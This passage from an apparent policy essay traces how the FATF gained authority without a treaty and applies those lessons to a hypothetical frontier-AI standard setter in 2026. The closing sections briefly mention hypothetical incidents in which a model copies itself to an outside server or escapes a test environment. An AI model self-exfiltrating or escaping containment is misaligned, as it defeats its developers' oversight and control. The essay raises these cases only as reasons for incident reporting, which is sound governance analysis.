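The public naming of countries was a harder problem. Some IMF directors considered it "at odds with the uniform, voluntary, and cooperative nature" of the Fund's assessments. They wanted the IMF to keep working with the FATF only if the naming stayed suspended, and were unhappy that the FATF had left open the possibility of further rounds. The FATF had replied that it had no plans for another at present. In effect, it had given up its most coercive instrument, at least for a few years, in exchange for the reach of the much larger IMF and World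 Bank.

### The Security Council

On 29 July 2005, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1617 (2005)*, which "strongly urges" all UN members to implement the FATF's forty recommendations and its nine special recommendations. China, which joined the FATF two years later, voted in favour. So did the Philippines, which the FATF had removed from its list of non-cooperative countries only that February.

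In the first paragraph of the same resolution, the Council "decides that all States shall" freeze the assets of listed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. UN members must carry out such decisions, but they may ignore what the Council only urges. The FATF standard therefore remained soft law, although it now had a much more prominent backer.

The Council went further in Resolution 2462, which it adopted unanimously in March 2019 under Chapter VII of the Charter (United Nations, 2019). Paragraph 5, which the Charity & Security Network reproduces, uses binding language to require states to make it a serious crime to provide money to terrorist organisations or individual terrorists for any purpose. The FATF had already asked states to do this. The 1999 convention covers only money for terrorist acts, so it might not cover paying a known bomber's rent.

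Marshall Billingslea, then president of the FATF, wrote in its anniversary history that its members had secured the principle "as binding international law". That is fair for this one rule, though much of the obligation was older. The UN's *Security Council adopts landmark resolution on countering terrorism financing* traces it partly to Resolution 1373 of 2001. But the Council again only urged countries to act on the Recommendations as a whole, as the FATF acknowledged in its statement on the vote.

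Binding orders had produced little compliance anyway. Countries had been under orders to freeze terrorists' assets since at least 2001. In a speech on the new resolution, the president of the FATF (2019) reported that only about half of the countries it had assessed had the necessary laws for such sanctions, and fewer than a fifth were applying them effectively. Governments may have found it harder to train officials to enforce the sanctions than to vote for them at the UN.

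### Banks that avoid risky countries

Commercial banks can enforce the FATF standard without meaning to. Suppose a bank in a small country needs an account at a bank in New York so that its customers can pay for imports in dollars. The account earns the New York bank $50,000 a year. The FATF then names the country as deficient, and the New York bank has to spend $80,000 a year on extra payment checks. It closes the account, and a wheat importer who has done nothing wrong has to find another way to pay. The importer has a reason to complain to the finance minister.

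This pressure has some basis in law. The Council of the European Communities wrote in the preamble to its 1991 directive that banks should pay special attention to transactions with countries that lacked comparable standards. The Treasury's 1993 regulations went further by letting British firms accept a foreign agent's written assurance that it had identified its clients, but only if a regulator oversaw the agent and its country had rules at least equivalent to the directive. Agents from countries with weaker rules could not count on this shortcut, so financial centres had a modest commercial reason to adopt the standard six years before the FATF published its first list.

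British law later referred directly to the FATF's decisions. If the FATF decided by consensus to apply counter-measures to a country outside the European Economic Area, the 2007 regulations gave the Treasury the power to order British firms not to do business with people from there.

Researchers disagree about how FATF listing affects capital flows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that capital inflows fell on average by 7.6 per cent of GDP when the FATF put a country on its milder list. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows*, found no general effect of blacklisting on international bank flows. The two studies cover different countries and types of capital flow. Countries also tend to get into political or economic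 trouble around the time they are listed, which makes the larger estimate hard to interpret.

### Why the FATF became entrenched

Scholars have offered several explanations for why so many governments used these channels, and most fit the years after 2000 reasonably well. The 1990s are a better test of these explanations because the FATF had not yet published a list of countries. It had made only a few public statements, against its members Turkey and Austria and, in February 1996, against a Seychelles law that offered large investors protection from prosecution.

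| Explanation | What it predicts for the 1990s |
| --- | --- |
| Power of large financial centres | The standard follows American and British preferences, and governments that depend on their markets adopt it first |
| Market pressure set off by listing | Little change, except in the few places that the FATF named publicly |
| Coercion and imitation | Few developing countries act, and some of those copy laws they barely use |
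| Learning through peer review | Members change their laws after evaluations, and the standard improves with experience |
| Persistence without proof | Ministers renew the mandate whatever the results |

### The power of large financial centres

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, starts from the advantage of the largest financial centres, above all the United States. When such a centre adopts a rule, others may copy it to attract business. Rules against money laundering give them the opposite incentive, because a small offshore centre earns fees from secret accounts while the drug crime happens elsewhere. Simmons therefore expects the large centres to use political pressure.

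*State Power and the Regulation of Illicit Activity in Global Finance* (Helleiner 1999) explains where that pressure comes from. International payments pass through a small number of systems in a few countries, so the governments of those countries can threaten to shut others out. The harshest penalty in the Kerry Amendment, a ban from dollar clearing, was a threat of this kind.

The early record supports this only in part. The G7 founded the FATF, supplied many of its examiners and escaped its harsher measures. But the United States did not get all it wanted. The FATF did not require other countries to copy the American system of central reporting for large cash transactions, and the Kerry Amendment had produced only one agreement by late 1990. Austria also resisted for years, although its banks needed access to dollars as much as other banks did.

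The explanation is hard to refute, because a threat can work without being carried out. Swiss officials knew what the United States could do to their banks, and that may have influenced them even if nobody mentioned it. Still, if American power had been the main force, the final text would probably look more like American law.

### Market pressure

Morse (2022) argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* that the FATF's power comes mainly from how banks react to its lists. Her 2019 article, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested this idea using data on when countries made terrorist financing a crime in line with the FATF standard. Under the listing process that the FATF operated from 2010, listed countries were significantly more likely than unlisted ones to adopt such laws. She also found that international banks moved resources away from listed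 countries, and that the threat of this gave governments a reason to comply.

This is the most careful statistical evidence for any of the explanations. It has a common weakness, which is that the FATF does not list countries at random. A listed government also receives a plan of action, visits from officials and pressure from its neighbours, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of the banks. Her data also concern a crime that is fairly easy to put into a statute. They are weaker evidence of whether prosecutors used the new laws.

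Listing cannot explain how the FATF got started. In November 1991, Zagaris already thought the FATF was persuading more countries to take part. By the end of 1999, every member government had a laundering offence that covered more than drug money.

The prediction is much more accurate for non-members. Progress in Africa and much of Asia was slow through the 1990s, while nearly half of the jurisdictions that the FATF listed as non-cooperative in June 2000 changed their laws within months. British and European rules on equivalent countries had existed for years by then, but they seem to have prompted few governments to act, perhaps because banks had no common list to consult.

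### Coercion and imitation

Sharman (2008) concludes in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* that developing countries rarely weighed costs against benefits before adopting expensive rules that had shown little benefit. Some feared being blacklisted, some copied the rules because respectable countries had them, and others did not want to lose business to a competitor with a better reputation.

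If Sharman is right, many countries should have had laws that their officials could hardly use. The IMF found this in its pilot, where many poorer countries had the essential legal elements but lacked the resources and training to apply them. A government that adopted the rules to solve its own problem would probably have found some money for enforcement. But the finding also fits a government that wanted to enforce its laws and was too poor to do so.

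Imitation explains only some of what governments did in the 1990s. Small overseas territories readily endorsed the Recommendations, partly to look respectable. African governments mostly did not adopt them, although they could see that rich countries had. The desire for a good reputation seems to have had limited effect until the FATF could damage a country's reputation.

Eastern European governments had a more concrete motive than imitation, because they needed to adopt the directive to join the European Union.

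### Learning from one another

In *Re-thinking FATF*, Nance (2018) disputes the emphasis on coercion. He argues that members agree on broad aims, pursue them in their own ways, review one another's results and then revise the standard. Most of FATF's work is a continuing exchange among specialists who have to explain their choices to one another, though the blacklists get more attention.

Members learning from their peers explains much of the 1990s record better than the FATF's lists, which did not yet exist. Members carried out about half of the first examiners' suggestions, although nobody had threatened most of them. The FATF turned some early interpretative notes into recommendations after a few years of use. Japan and Singapore extended their offences soon after the plenary discussed their second evaluations.

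However, members mostly learned whether other countries had carried out the rules. They learned much less about whether the rules reduced crime, because few governments collected the statistics. Discussion alone also failed to persuade Turkey and Austria to comply.

### Persistence without proof

*Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2014) examined how the FATF, its regional bodies and the IMF assessed countries. It found that evaluators made little use of data on crime or its proceeds, and that nobody had shown that the system's benefits exceeded its costs. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2019), by the same three scholars, asked why such a costly system had lasted without that evidence.

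This explanation best predicts what happened to the mandate, which ministers renewed in 1994 and 1998 although the FATF could not estimate how much laundering it had prevented. It is less useful for explaining why governments adopted the rules, or why some acted years before others. Governments may also have in mind benefits that have little to do with laundering, since identity checks and five years of bank records help tax inspectors and detectives with many kinds of case.

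Evidence from outside the FATF gives reason to doubt the rules' effects. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) posed as consultants and wrote to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries to ask for a shell company. Almost half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries. Firms were no more likely to follow the FATF's rules when the researchers mentioned them in their message.

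The result for tax havens suggests that pressure from the FATF and its members worked where they had applied it for years. It also suggests that the cocaine dealer in the restaurant example might have been better off buying a shell company in the United States than in the Cayman Islands.

### The part that European law played

European law may explain more about the 1990s than any of these accounts, though none of them gives it a leading role. In 1992 the FATF expected the directive to bind 18 member governments. Six of these were outside the Community but were due to join the European Economic Area. Switzerland was one of the six, but its voters rejected the agreement that December.

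The directive applied to Sweden but not to Switzerland, which allows an unplanned comparison. Both were rich founding members of the FATF, outside the Community at the time, and subject to the same evaluations. When the FATF evaluated Sweden in 1992, it expected Swedish legislation under the directive to introduce a duty to report suspicions. Sweden's law took effect at the start of 1994. Switzerland did not introduce the duty until 1998, and Canada, which the directive also didn't cover, did not do so until 2001.

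The comparison is imperfect because Swiss banks had more to lose from a reporting duty than Swedish ones, and Australia required reports without any European pressure. But across the whole membership, compliance also rose most just after the directive's deadline.

The FATF therefore owed much of its early success to European law, which it had no power to pass itself. Outside Europe it had to rely on persuasion for most of the 1990s, so its results there were mixed. From 2000, listing non-cooperative countries gave it a substitute for European law, and the IMF and the World Bank soon provided another. Power, markets and learning all contributed, but at different times and for different countries.

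### What a treaty would have offered

A treaty on money laundering would have placed governments under a legal duty to one another and given judges a firm basis for extraditing launderers or handing over bank records. Countries outside the FATF would have taken part in the negotiations. The treaty could also have set up a court or tribunal to hear governments that thought their listing unfair. An IMF handbook on terrorist financing lists the 1999 convention and the Security Council's resolutions as formal sources of obligation, but treats the FATF's rules separately as something countries were invited to implement.

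The main drawback of a treaty would have been delay. In mid-1992, three and a half years after the Vienna Convention was adopted, only ten of the FATF's 26 member governments had ratified it. According to the FATF, a majority of the same governments already followed most of its recommendations on customer identification and record-keeping, issued little more than two years earlier. This comparison somewhat overstates the FATF's speed, because many banks had checked customers' identity before 1990 and the figures came from self-assessment. Ratifying the Convention also required some governments to rewrite their criminal law.

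Revising a treaty would have been even slower. The FATF rewrote its standard in 1996, 2003 and 2012, and each time it needed only a decision of its plenary. Under a treaty, some governments would have ratified each new version while others kept an old one. After the 2003 revision, for example, a bank might have had to identify a shell company's real owner in one country but not in another. Negotiators would also have had a reason to weaken the original text because it would be hard to change later.

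Governments used both a treaty and the FATF's standards to fight money laundering. The United Nations convention against organised crime, adopted in November 2000, took effect almost three years later. It requires states to make laundering a crime and supervise their banks, and calls on them to use international organisations' initiatives as a guideline for that supervision. The FATF in turn recommends that countries ratify the treaty. This division of labour is sensible because criminal offences and extradition change slowly and need a firm legal basis, while banking rules have to keep up with new ways of moving money.

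Gaining legal force without a treaty leaves a gap in accountability. Britain's five-year rule passed from experts in Paris to ministers in Luxembourg and then to the Treasury, and the House of Commons never had to pass an act. The European Parliament had at least proposed amendments to the directive. A country outside the FATF whose banks lose their foreign accounts after a listing has less recourse. It can argue its case to the FATF's reviewers, but it cannot challenge the decision in court.

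## Starting an AI standard setter on a small scale

The FATF wrote its first rules in nine months with 16 members and no staff of its own. About 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards. Since 2023, researchers and companies have asked whether governments could start a standard setter in a similar way for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

### Who has made the comparison

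*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four bodies that governments might create: a scientific commission, an organisation to set safety standards, a partnership to spread access to advanced models, and a joint research project on safety. It cites the FATF as a precedent for the standards organisation. The FATF's monitoring falls between having countries only report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, and sending inspectors to sites, as happens with nuclear material and might one day happen with large data centres.

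Ho and colleagues also note that many countries outside the FATF adopt its standard because they think it serves their interests. This motive seems weak, since most non-members moved slowly through the 1990s until the FATF began naming them in 2000.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, built a penalty into their plan from the start. They borrowed from the FATF and from the United Nations agencies for aviation and shipping. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies:

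1. Some states agree on minimum rules for civilian AI.
2. Each state puts the rules into its own law and has a national regulator apply them to companies.
3. The organisation examines how well the state does this and decides whether to certify it.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified states, and may also stop selling them specialised chips.
5. After a transition period, a state must enforce these bans to keep its own certificate.

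The fifth step deals with governments' common tendency to leave enforcement to others. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own access to the other markets.

The approach works in aviation, where airliners have a known nationality and the United States can keep out airlines from countries with poor safety oversight. But if a carmaker buys a gearbox whose designer used an uncertified AI model, customs officers won't be able to tell by inspecting the gearbox.

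Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) came out of a workshop with experts on six international institutions, including the FATF. Julia Morse, who had studied the FATF's blacklists, wrote its historical overview. Microsoft concluded that governments should focus less on which institution AI governance most resembles and more on which functions it needs. It puts the FATF under one of four functions, setting common standards and getting countries to apply them consistently. This advice is sensible because the FATF has never built scientific consensus or shared out technology, and an AI body modelled on it would probably do neither well.

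Employees of AI companies have written a good part of this literature. Ho's co-authors included people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and two of Trager's were at Microsoft. They know the technology well, but their employers would have to follow the rules. The FATF had the opposite problem in 1990, when it wrote rules for banks largely without their involvement.

*The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model*, which Shankar wrote for the Responsible AI Institute, an industry-backed non-profit, compared the FATF with the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on AI. Shankar saw the FATF as proof that a G7 project can become global, and likened national AI safety institutes to financial intelligence units. The two are only loosely alike, since a financial intelligence unit receives reports from banks every day and a safety institute mainly tests models. Shankar also doubted that listing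 countries would transfer easily to AI. The G7 would have to restrict a listed country's access to AI systems or cloud computing, and its members would first need to agree much more closely on AI policy.

Two papers from 2026 use the FATF for more technical purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a suggestion by Lennart Heim and colleagues that governments could coordinate oversight of computing power through common standards and peer review, without a treaty. Heim and colleagues also point out that a developer could split a training run among several cloud companies, much as a money launderer can split $50,000 into six deposits to stay below a $10,000 reporting threshold. Splitting a training run is harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The comparison doesn't apply when a developer owns its chips, since there is no cloud company to notice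 the training run.

*Beyond Training* (2026) looks at the use of finished models and treats anti-money-laundering rules as a closer parallel than medicine monitoring or aviation incident reporting. Banks show that companies can check customers and transactions in very large numbers, and that evasion across borders is hard to contain without international coordination.

### Proposals in 2026

The most prominent recent proposal is for a national body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). FINRA is the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council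 on Foreign Relations later that month, judged that the industry and the administration could soon converge on such a body.

A FINRA for AI would examine companies, whereas the FATF examines governments. The two kinds of body could work together, because an international group needs competent national regulators to examine. But if the United States led the only AI standard setter, other governments would have to follow rules they had no vote on, as the FATF's non-members do.

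A report by the Strategic Foresight Group, launched in Geneva in July, is closer to a first list of recommendations. It calls for common safety standards, tests before deployment and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*.

National leaders have taken up the subject too. The G7 leaders had a working lunch with Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other technology executives at their summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. In September several heads of state issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, welcomed leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Four days later the institute's policy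 director urged governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*).

### The small bodies of late 2026

The Hiroshima AI Process began in May 2023 and produced principles and a code of conduct for developers that October. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code. Participating companies answer a questionnaire about how they assess risks, test their models and protect them from theft, and the OECD publishes the answers. This is much like the FATF's first self-assessment, except that companies fill in the form and anyone can read it. Outsiders can challenge a doubtful answer, but no examiner checks the answers, and companies can decline to take part.

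The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Specialists from its members test models together and compare methods. They don't write rules for governments, but a standard setter would need people like them to draft its tests and serve as examiners.

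China is not a member of the network, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) names five Chinese counterparts to the safety institutes, including the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a separate dialogue on AI between the two governments and a line of communication for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. When the two presidents met again in November, in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

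| | Hiroshima process | International network | US–China dialogue | FATF in June 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written rules | Code for companies | None for governments | None published | Forty Recommendations for governments |
| Checks | Companies' own reports | Joint tests of models | None announced | Self-assessment and four examinations |
| Staff | OECD | Members' institutes | Two governments' officials | Small secretariat at the OECD |
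| China takes part | No | No | Yes | No |

Between them, these bodies have a text, testers, a secretariat and China, but no single one has all four. None of them examines governments.

### The FATF's timetable from December 2026

Suppose that a group of governments convened an AI task force in December 2026 and moved exactly as fast as the FATF.

| Step | FATF date | Month | AI task force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
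| First meeting | September 1989 | 2 | February 2027 |
| Experts adopt the first standard | February 1990 | 7 | July 2027 |
| Publication, with ministers' approval | April 1990 | 9 | September 2027 |
| G7 leaders commit to carrying it out | July 1990 | 12 | December 2027 |
| Agreement on peer review and a secretariat | April to June 1991 | 21–23 | September to November 2028 |
| Examiners visit the first country | January 1992 | 30 | June 2029 |
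| First round of examinations ends | June 1995 | 71 | November 2032 |
| Reporting becomes mandatory | June 1996 | 83 | November 2033 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial and deliberate slowdown. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI met its target, examiners would reach their first country 15 months later.

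Forecasts like these could easily be wrong by years. But even if such AI arrived as late as 2030, the standard would not require companies to report accidents until about three years later.

Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the structure of an AI regime within six months of a summit, with the standards to follow. It would be hard to draft the text of such an agreement much faster. The FATF's founders saved that time by writing one paragraph and letting the experts start.

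An AI task force could more easily shorten the 23-month gap between the FATF's standard and its first examination. The gap was that long largely because members first tried self-assessment and then had to decide whether to examine one another at all. An AI task force could agree on examinations when it is founded and send a team to the convening country three months after adopting its text. The first examination would then take place in October 2027 instead of June 2029.

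An AI standard setter could require companies to report accidents in its first text. The FATF took more than six years to make reporting mandatory, partly because some of its members prohibited bankers from telling the authorities about a customer. Few countries prohibit AI companies from reporting accidents. Companies would still worry about lawsuits and trade secrets, so the text would have to protect those that report in good faith, as the FATF's text did in 1990.

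National legislation is the hardest step to speed up. The FATF's record-keeping rule took four years to become binding on British banks, even with a European directive behind it. A first AI standard should therefore consist mostly of measures that governments can obtain under existing laws or by agreement with developers. Switzerland took the second approach in the 1970s, when its banks agreed among themselves to identify their customers.

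### Membership

The FATF's founders invited countries where launderers kept their money. The founders of an AI equivalent could invite the few countries that have leading AI developers, large cloud companies or factories for advanced chips. A dozen governments could cover most of these companies and factories.

A group without China would agree sooner. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, observes that clubs can often move faster because their members are already somewhat aligned. It leaves open whether an informal club would be enough at first. Ho and colleagues see the same advantage but warn that a club may find it harder to bring in other countries later.

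The FATF's history may not answer that warning. China joined in 2007 and accepted a standard it had not helped write, but Chinese banks were a small part of international finance in 1990. Chinese developers are now among the strongest in AI, and anyone can download many of their models. American companies would have reason to complain about rules that their main rivals could ignore.

Switzerland's part in founding the Task Force is a better precedent for including China in an AI standard than China's own late entry. Switzerland had the most to lose from the rules of any invited country, and France eventually accepted that all fifteen governments, including Switzerland's, should set them. If China is to take part in an AI standard, it would be best to invite it while the text is still a draft.

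The founders would also have to decide how members vote. Trager and colleagues list weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to keep powerful states involved, and note that consensus tends to favour those states in practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Similar seats would guarantee the United States and China a place without giving either a veto.

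Many governments would object to any small group. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a study from the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for a system centred on the United Nations and points to China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who co-led the study, had earlier co-written work with Trager. The two approaches are closer than they look, because Trager and colleagues wanted a core group to manage the process with input from all UN members. The FATF did not ask for such input until 2002, and its rule on charities shows what can happen when the people affected are left out of the discussions.

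### A narrow subject

The FATF started with the laundering of drug money through banks. An AI task force could start with the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, or that developers lose control of a highly autonomous system. Microsoft gives similar examples of risks that are already widely agreed on. Members would not have to argue about copyright, political speech or jobs, which even close allies disagree about.

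AI is harder to divide up than crime, however. One model can write software, plan experiments and imitate a bank manager, so rules about a single danger may miss the next one. The FATF had this problem when its money-laundering offence covered only drug money and prosecutors could not prove where the cash came from. Similarly, if developers had to report only biological incidents, a company that found its model had copied itself to an outside server would not have to report it. The task force could avoid this by limiting the rules to a few very capable models and requiring developers to report any serious incident involving them.

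It would then have to define "very capable", and a fixed definition would soon be out of date. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, training that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million at the end of 2028 and roughly $35,000 in November 2033. If the task force set a cost threshold and waited as long as the FATF did to make its first revision, a graduate student might be able to train a model as powerful as those the threshold was meant to cover. *Beyond Training* draws a useful lesson from finance that regulators should be able to adjust thresholds instead of having them fixed in law.

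### Firm and flexible wording

Only about half of the original Forty Recommendations were firm. A similar mix of firm and flexible recommendations would help an AI group finish by July 2027. The group could be firm about what leading developers already do, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and flexible about what governments still dispute, such as whether outsiders must run the tests.

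The danger is that the most important item ends up among the flexible ones, as reporting did in 1990. A task force that had to accept "permit or require" could let the phrase expire after six months. Members would then have to require reports unless they all agreed to wait. In a group that works by consensus, governments that want the weaker rule would have to persuade the others to keep it.

Interpretative notes are also worth copying, because the FATF could issue them without reopening its main text. Ho and colleagues expect standard setting to be too slow for AI and suggest that an organisation work with faster expert bodies. The network's specialists could revise a technical annex every three months. But the task force should admit when an annex changes what developers have to do. The FATF at first refused to admit that its notes made this kind of change.

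### The secretariat and the expiry date

The OECD is the obvious host, since it already runs the Hiroshima reporting scheme and has housed the FATF for 35 years. It could provide offices, payroll and some experienced staff within weeks. But China is not an OECD member and might conclude that the rules belonged to other countries. If China took part, Singapore or Switzerland might be easier for both sides to accept.

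A very small secretariat would be riskier for AI than it was for banking. The FATF relied on members' officials, and most finance ministries had people who understood banks. Most governments have few people who can judge a safety test of a frontier model, and AI companies can pay them far more than governments can. Without a shared pool of examiners, American and British specialists would probably do most of the work. Trager and colleagues add that a permanent secretariat independent of the members seems to make an organisation more credible and effective.

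An expiry date would again make it easier to join. A government unsure about AI rules can more readily send experts to a one-year project than support a permanent agency. But an expiry date also creates the risk that one government will block renewal. The FATF's members took that risk, although its later renewals were close to a formality. The risk would be greater in a group with both the United States and China, because either could threaten to end the work over a dispute about chips or Taiwan.

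A single short term followed by a review might be the best compromise. The founders could state in advance what the group must do during that term to continue, such as examine at least three members and receive incident reports from every leading developer.

### Examining governments first

Early examinations would show whether members were serious. They would also show the drafters which parts of the text were too vague to check, before other countries copied them.

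The usual objection is that examiners might steal secrets. Trager and colleagues warn that states could use a monitoring organisation to obtain developers' technology, and note that observers believe something similar happened at the IAEA. The FATF's method reduces this danger because its teams examine governments. Without seeing the model itself, an AI team could ask whether a regulator has the power to see a company's safety tests, whether it employs anyone who understands them and whether it has ever delayed a release.

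A visit of three working days would be enough to answer the first two questions. The third is harder to answer, and so is whether the tests detect real dangers. The FATF's examiners tried to judge effectiveness in the 1990s but seldom reached firm conclusions, because few governments kept the necessary statistics. An AI task force should ask for figures from the start, such as how many incidents were reported and how long regulators took to respond.

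Outsiders can do some of this without permission. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries from S (the highest) to D. For standard setting, it uses public searches to check, among other things, whether a country has published AI standards, takes part in the main international committee on them and has a testing or certification scheme. Such grades are independent and inexpensive to produce. But like the yes-or-no answers of 1991, they mostly record whether something exists, and they cannot show whether a regulator has read any test reports.

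The convening country should be the first to be reviewed, as France was. If the United States convened the group, its government would be accepting a kind of scrutiny that no G7 country has faced over AI.

### Treaties and laws to build on

The FATF's founders had a new treaty that defined the offence of laundering drug money, and the Basel principles on how banks should check customers. Their advantage over the founders of an AI standard setter was smaller than it looks, because most of the national laws came later and most members had yet to ratify the treaty in mid-1992. The treaty was most useful as a source of wording that countries had already agreed on.

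Agreed wording on AI also exists in the Hiroshima code, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the European Union's AI Act and technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization. China has issued an AI safety framework, revised it in 2025, and adopted rules on generative AI. Drafters could compare these texts and start with what they have in common.

The larger gap is in methods. In 1990 banks already knew how to check passports and keep records because they had done both for years. Developers can test whether a model helps with a dangerous task, but no test can yet prove that it is safe in all conditions. A firm recommendation to "test models before release" could therefore create a lot of paperwork without making models much safer.

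### A crime and an industry

Every government in the FATF agreed that laundering was wrong, even if some of their banks profited from it. But AI development is legal, and governments want their own companies to lead it. Rules that delay a release cost money and may reduce a country's military advantage, so a government may want its rivals to follow them but be reluctant to follow them itself.

The comparison works best where AI companies resemble honest banks and the danger comes from a customer. Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants a terrorist to get help with a pathogen, and both can ask companies to watch for suspicious users. The comparison works less well for loss of control, where the danger is the company's own product, and asking the company to report it is more like asking a bank to report itself.

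Partial compliance is also less useful in AI than it is against money laundering. Austria kept its anonymous passbooks for ten years without ruining the FATF's whole effort. But if eleven of twelve leading AI developers followed a safety rule, the twelfth could still cause a catastrophe.

### Rival governments

The FATF's founders were allies or friendly neutrals. They trusted one another enough to share police methods, and the United States could pressure everyone through the dollar. When relations with Russia, a later member, broke down, the other members suspended it. An AI standard setter that depended on both leading AI powers could not suspend one of them and keep functioning.

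Advanced chips give the United States and its partners an advantage somewhat like the one the dollar provides, and Trager and colleagues propose letting certified countries deny chips to others. But American, Japanese and Dutch export controls already keep certain chips and chipmaking machines from China, so a threat to withhold them has little force. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for compliance, but that would help a rival whose military might use the chips. The World Internet Conference study argues that such controls make countries less willing to cooperate.

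Rivals have still agreed on narrow rules when a third party worried them both. China and the United States both voted for the sanctions on North Korea that Recommendation 7 requires countries to enforce. But such agreement can fail quickly, as the later dispute over Iran shows.

Ho and colleagues expect states to be reluctant to accept strict limits on their own AI development, because they fear that others will cheat and that inspectors will learn their secrets. Sharing incident reports requires less trust. A company can describe how its model escaped a test environment without revealing how it trained the model, and other states can use the warning even if they suspect that some incidents go unreported.
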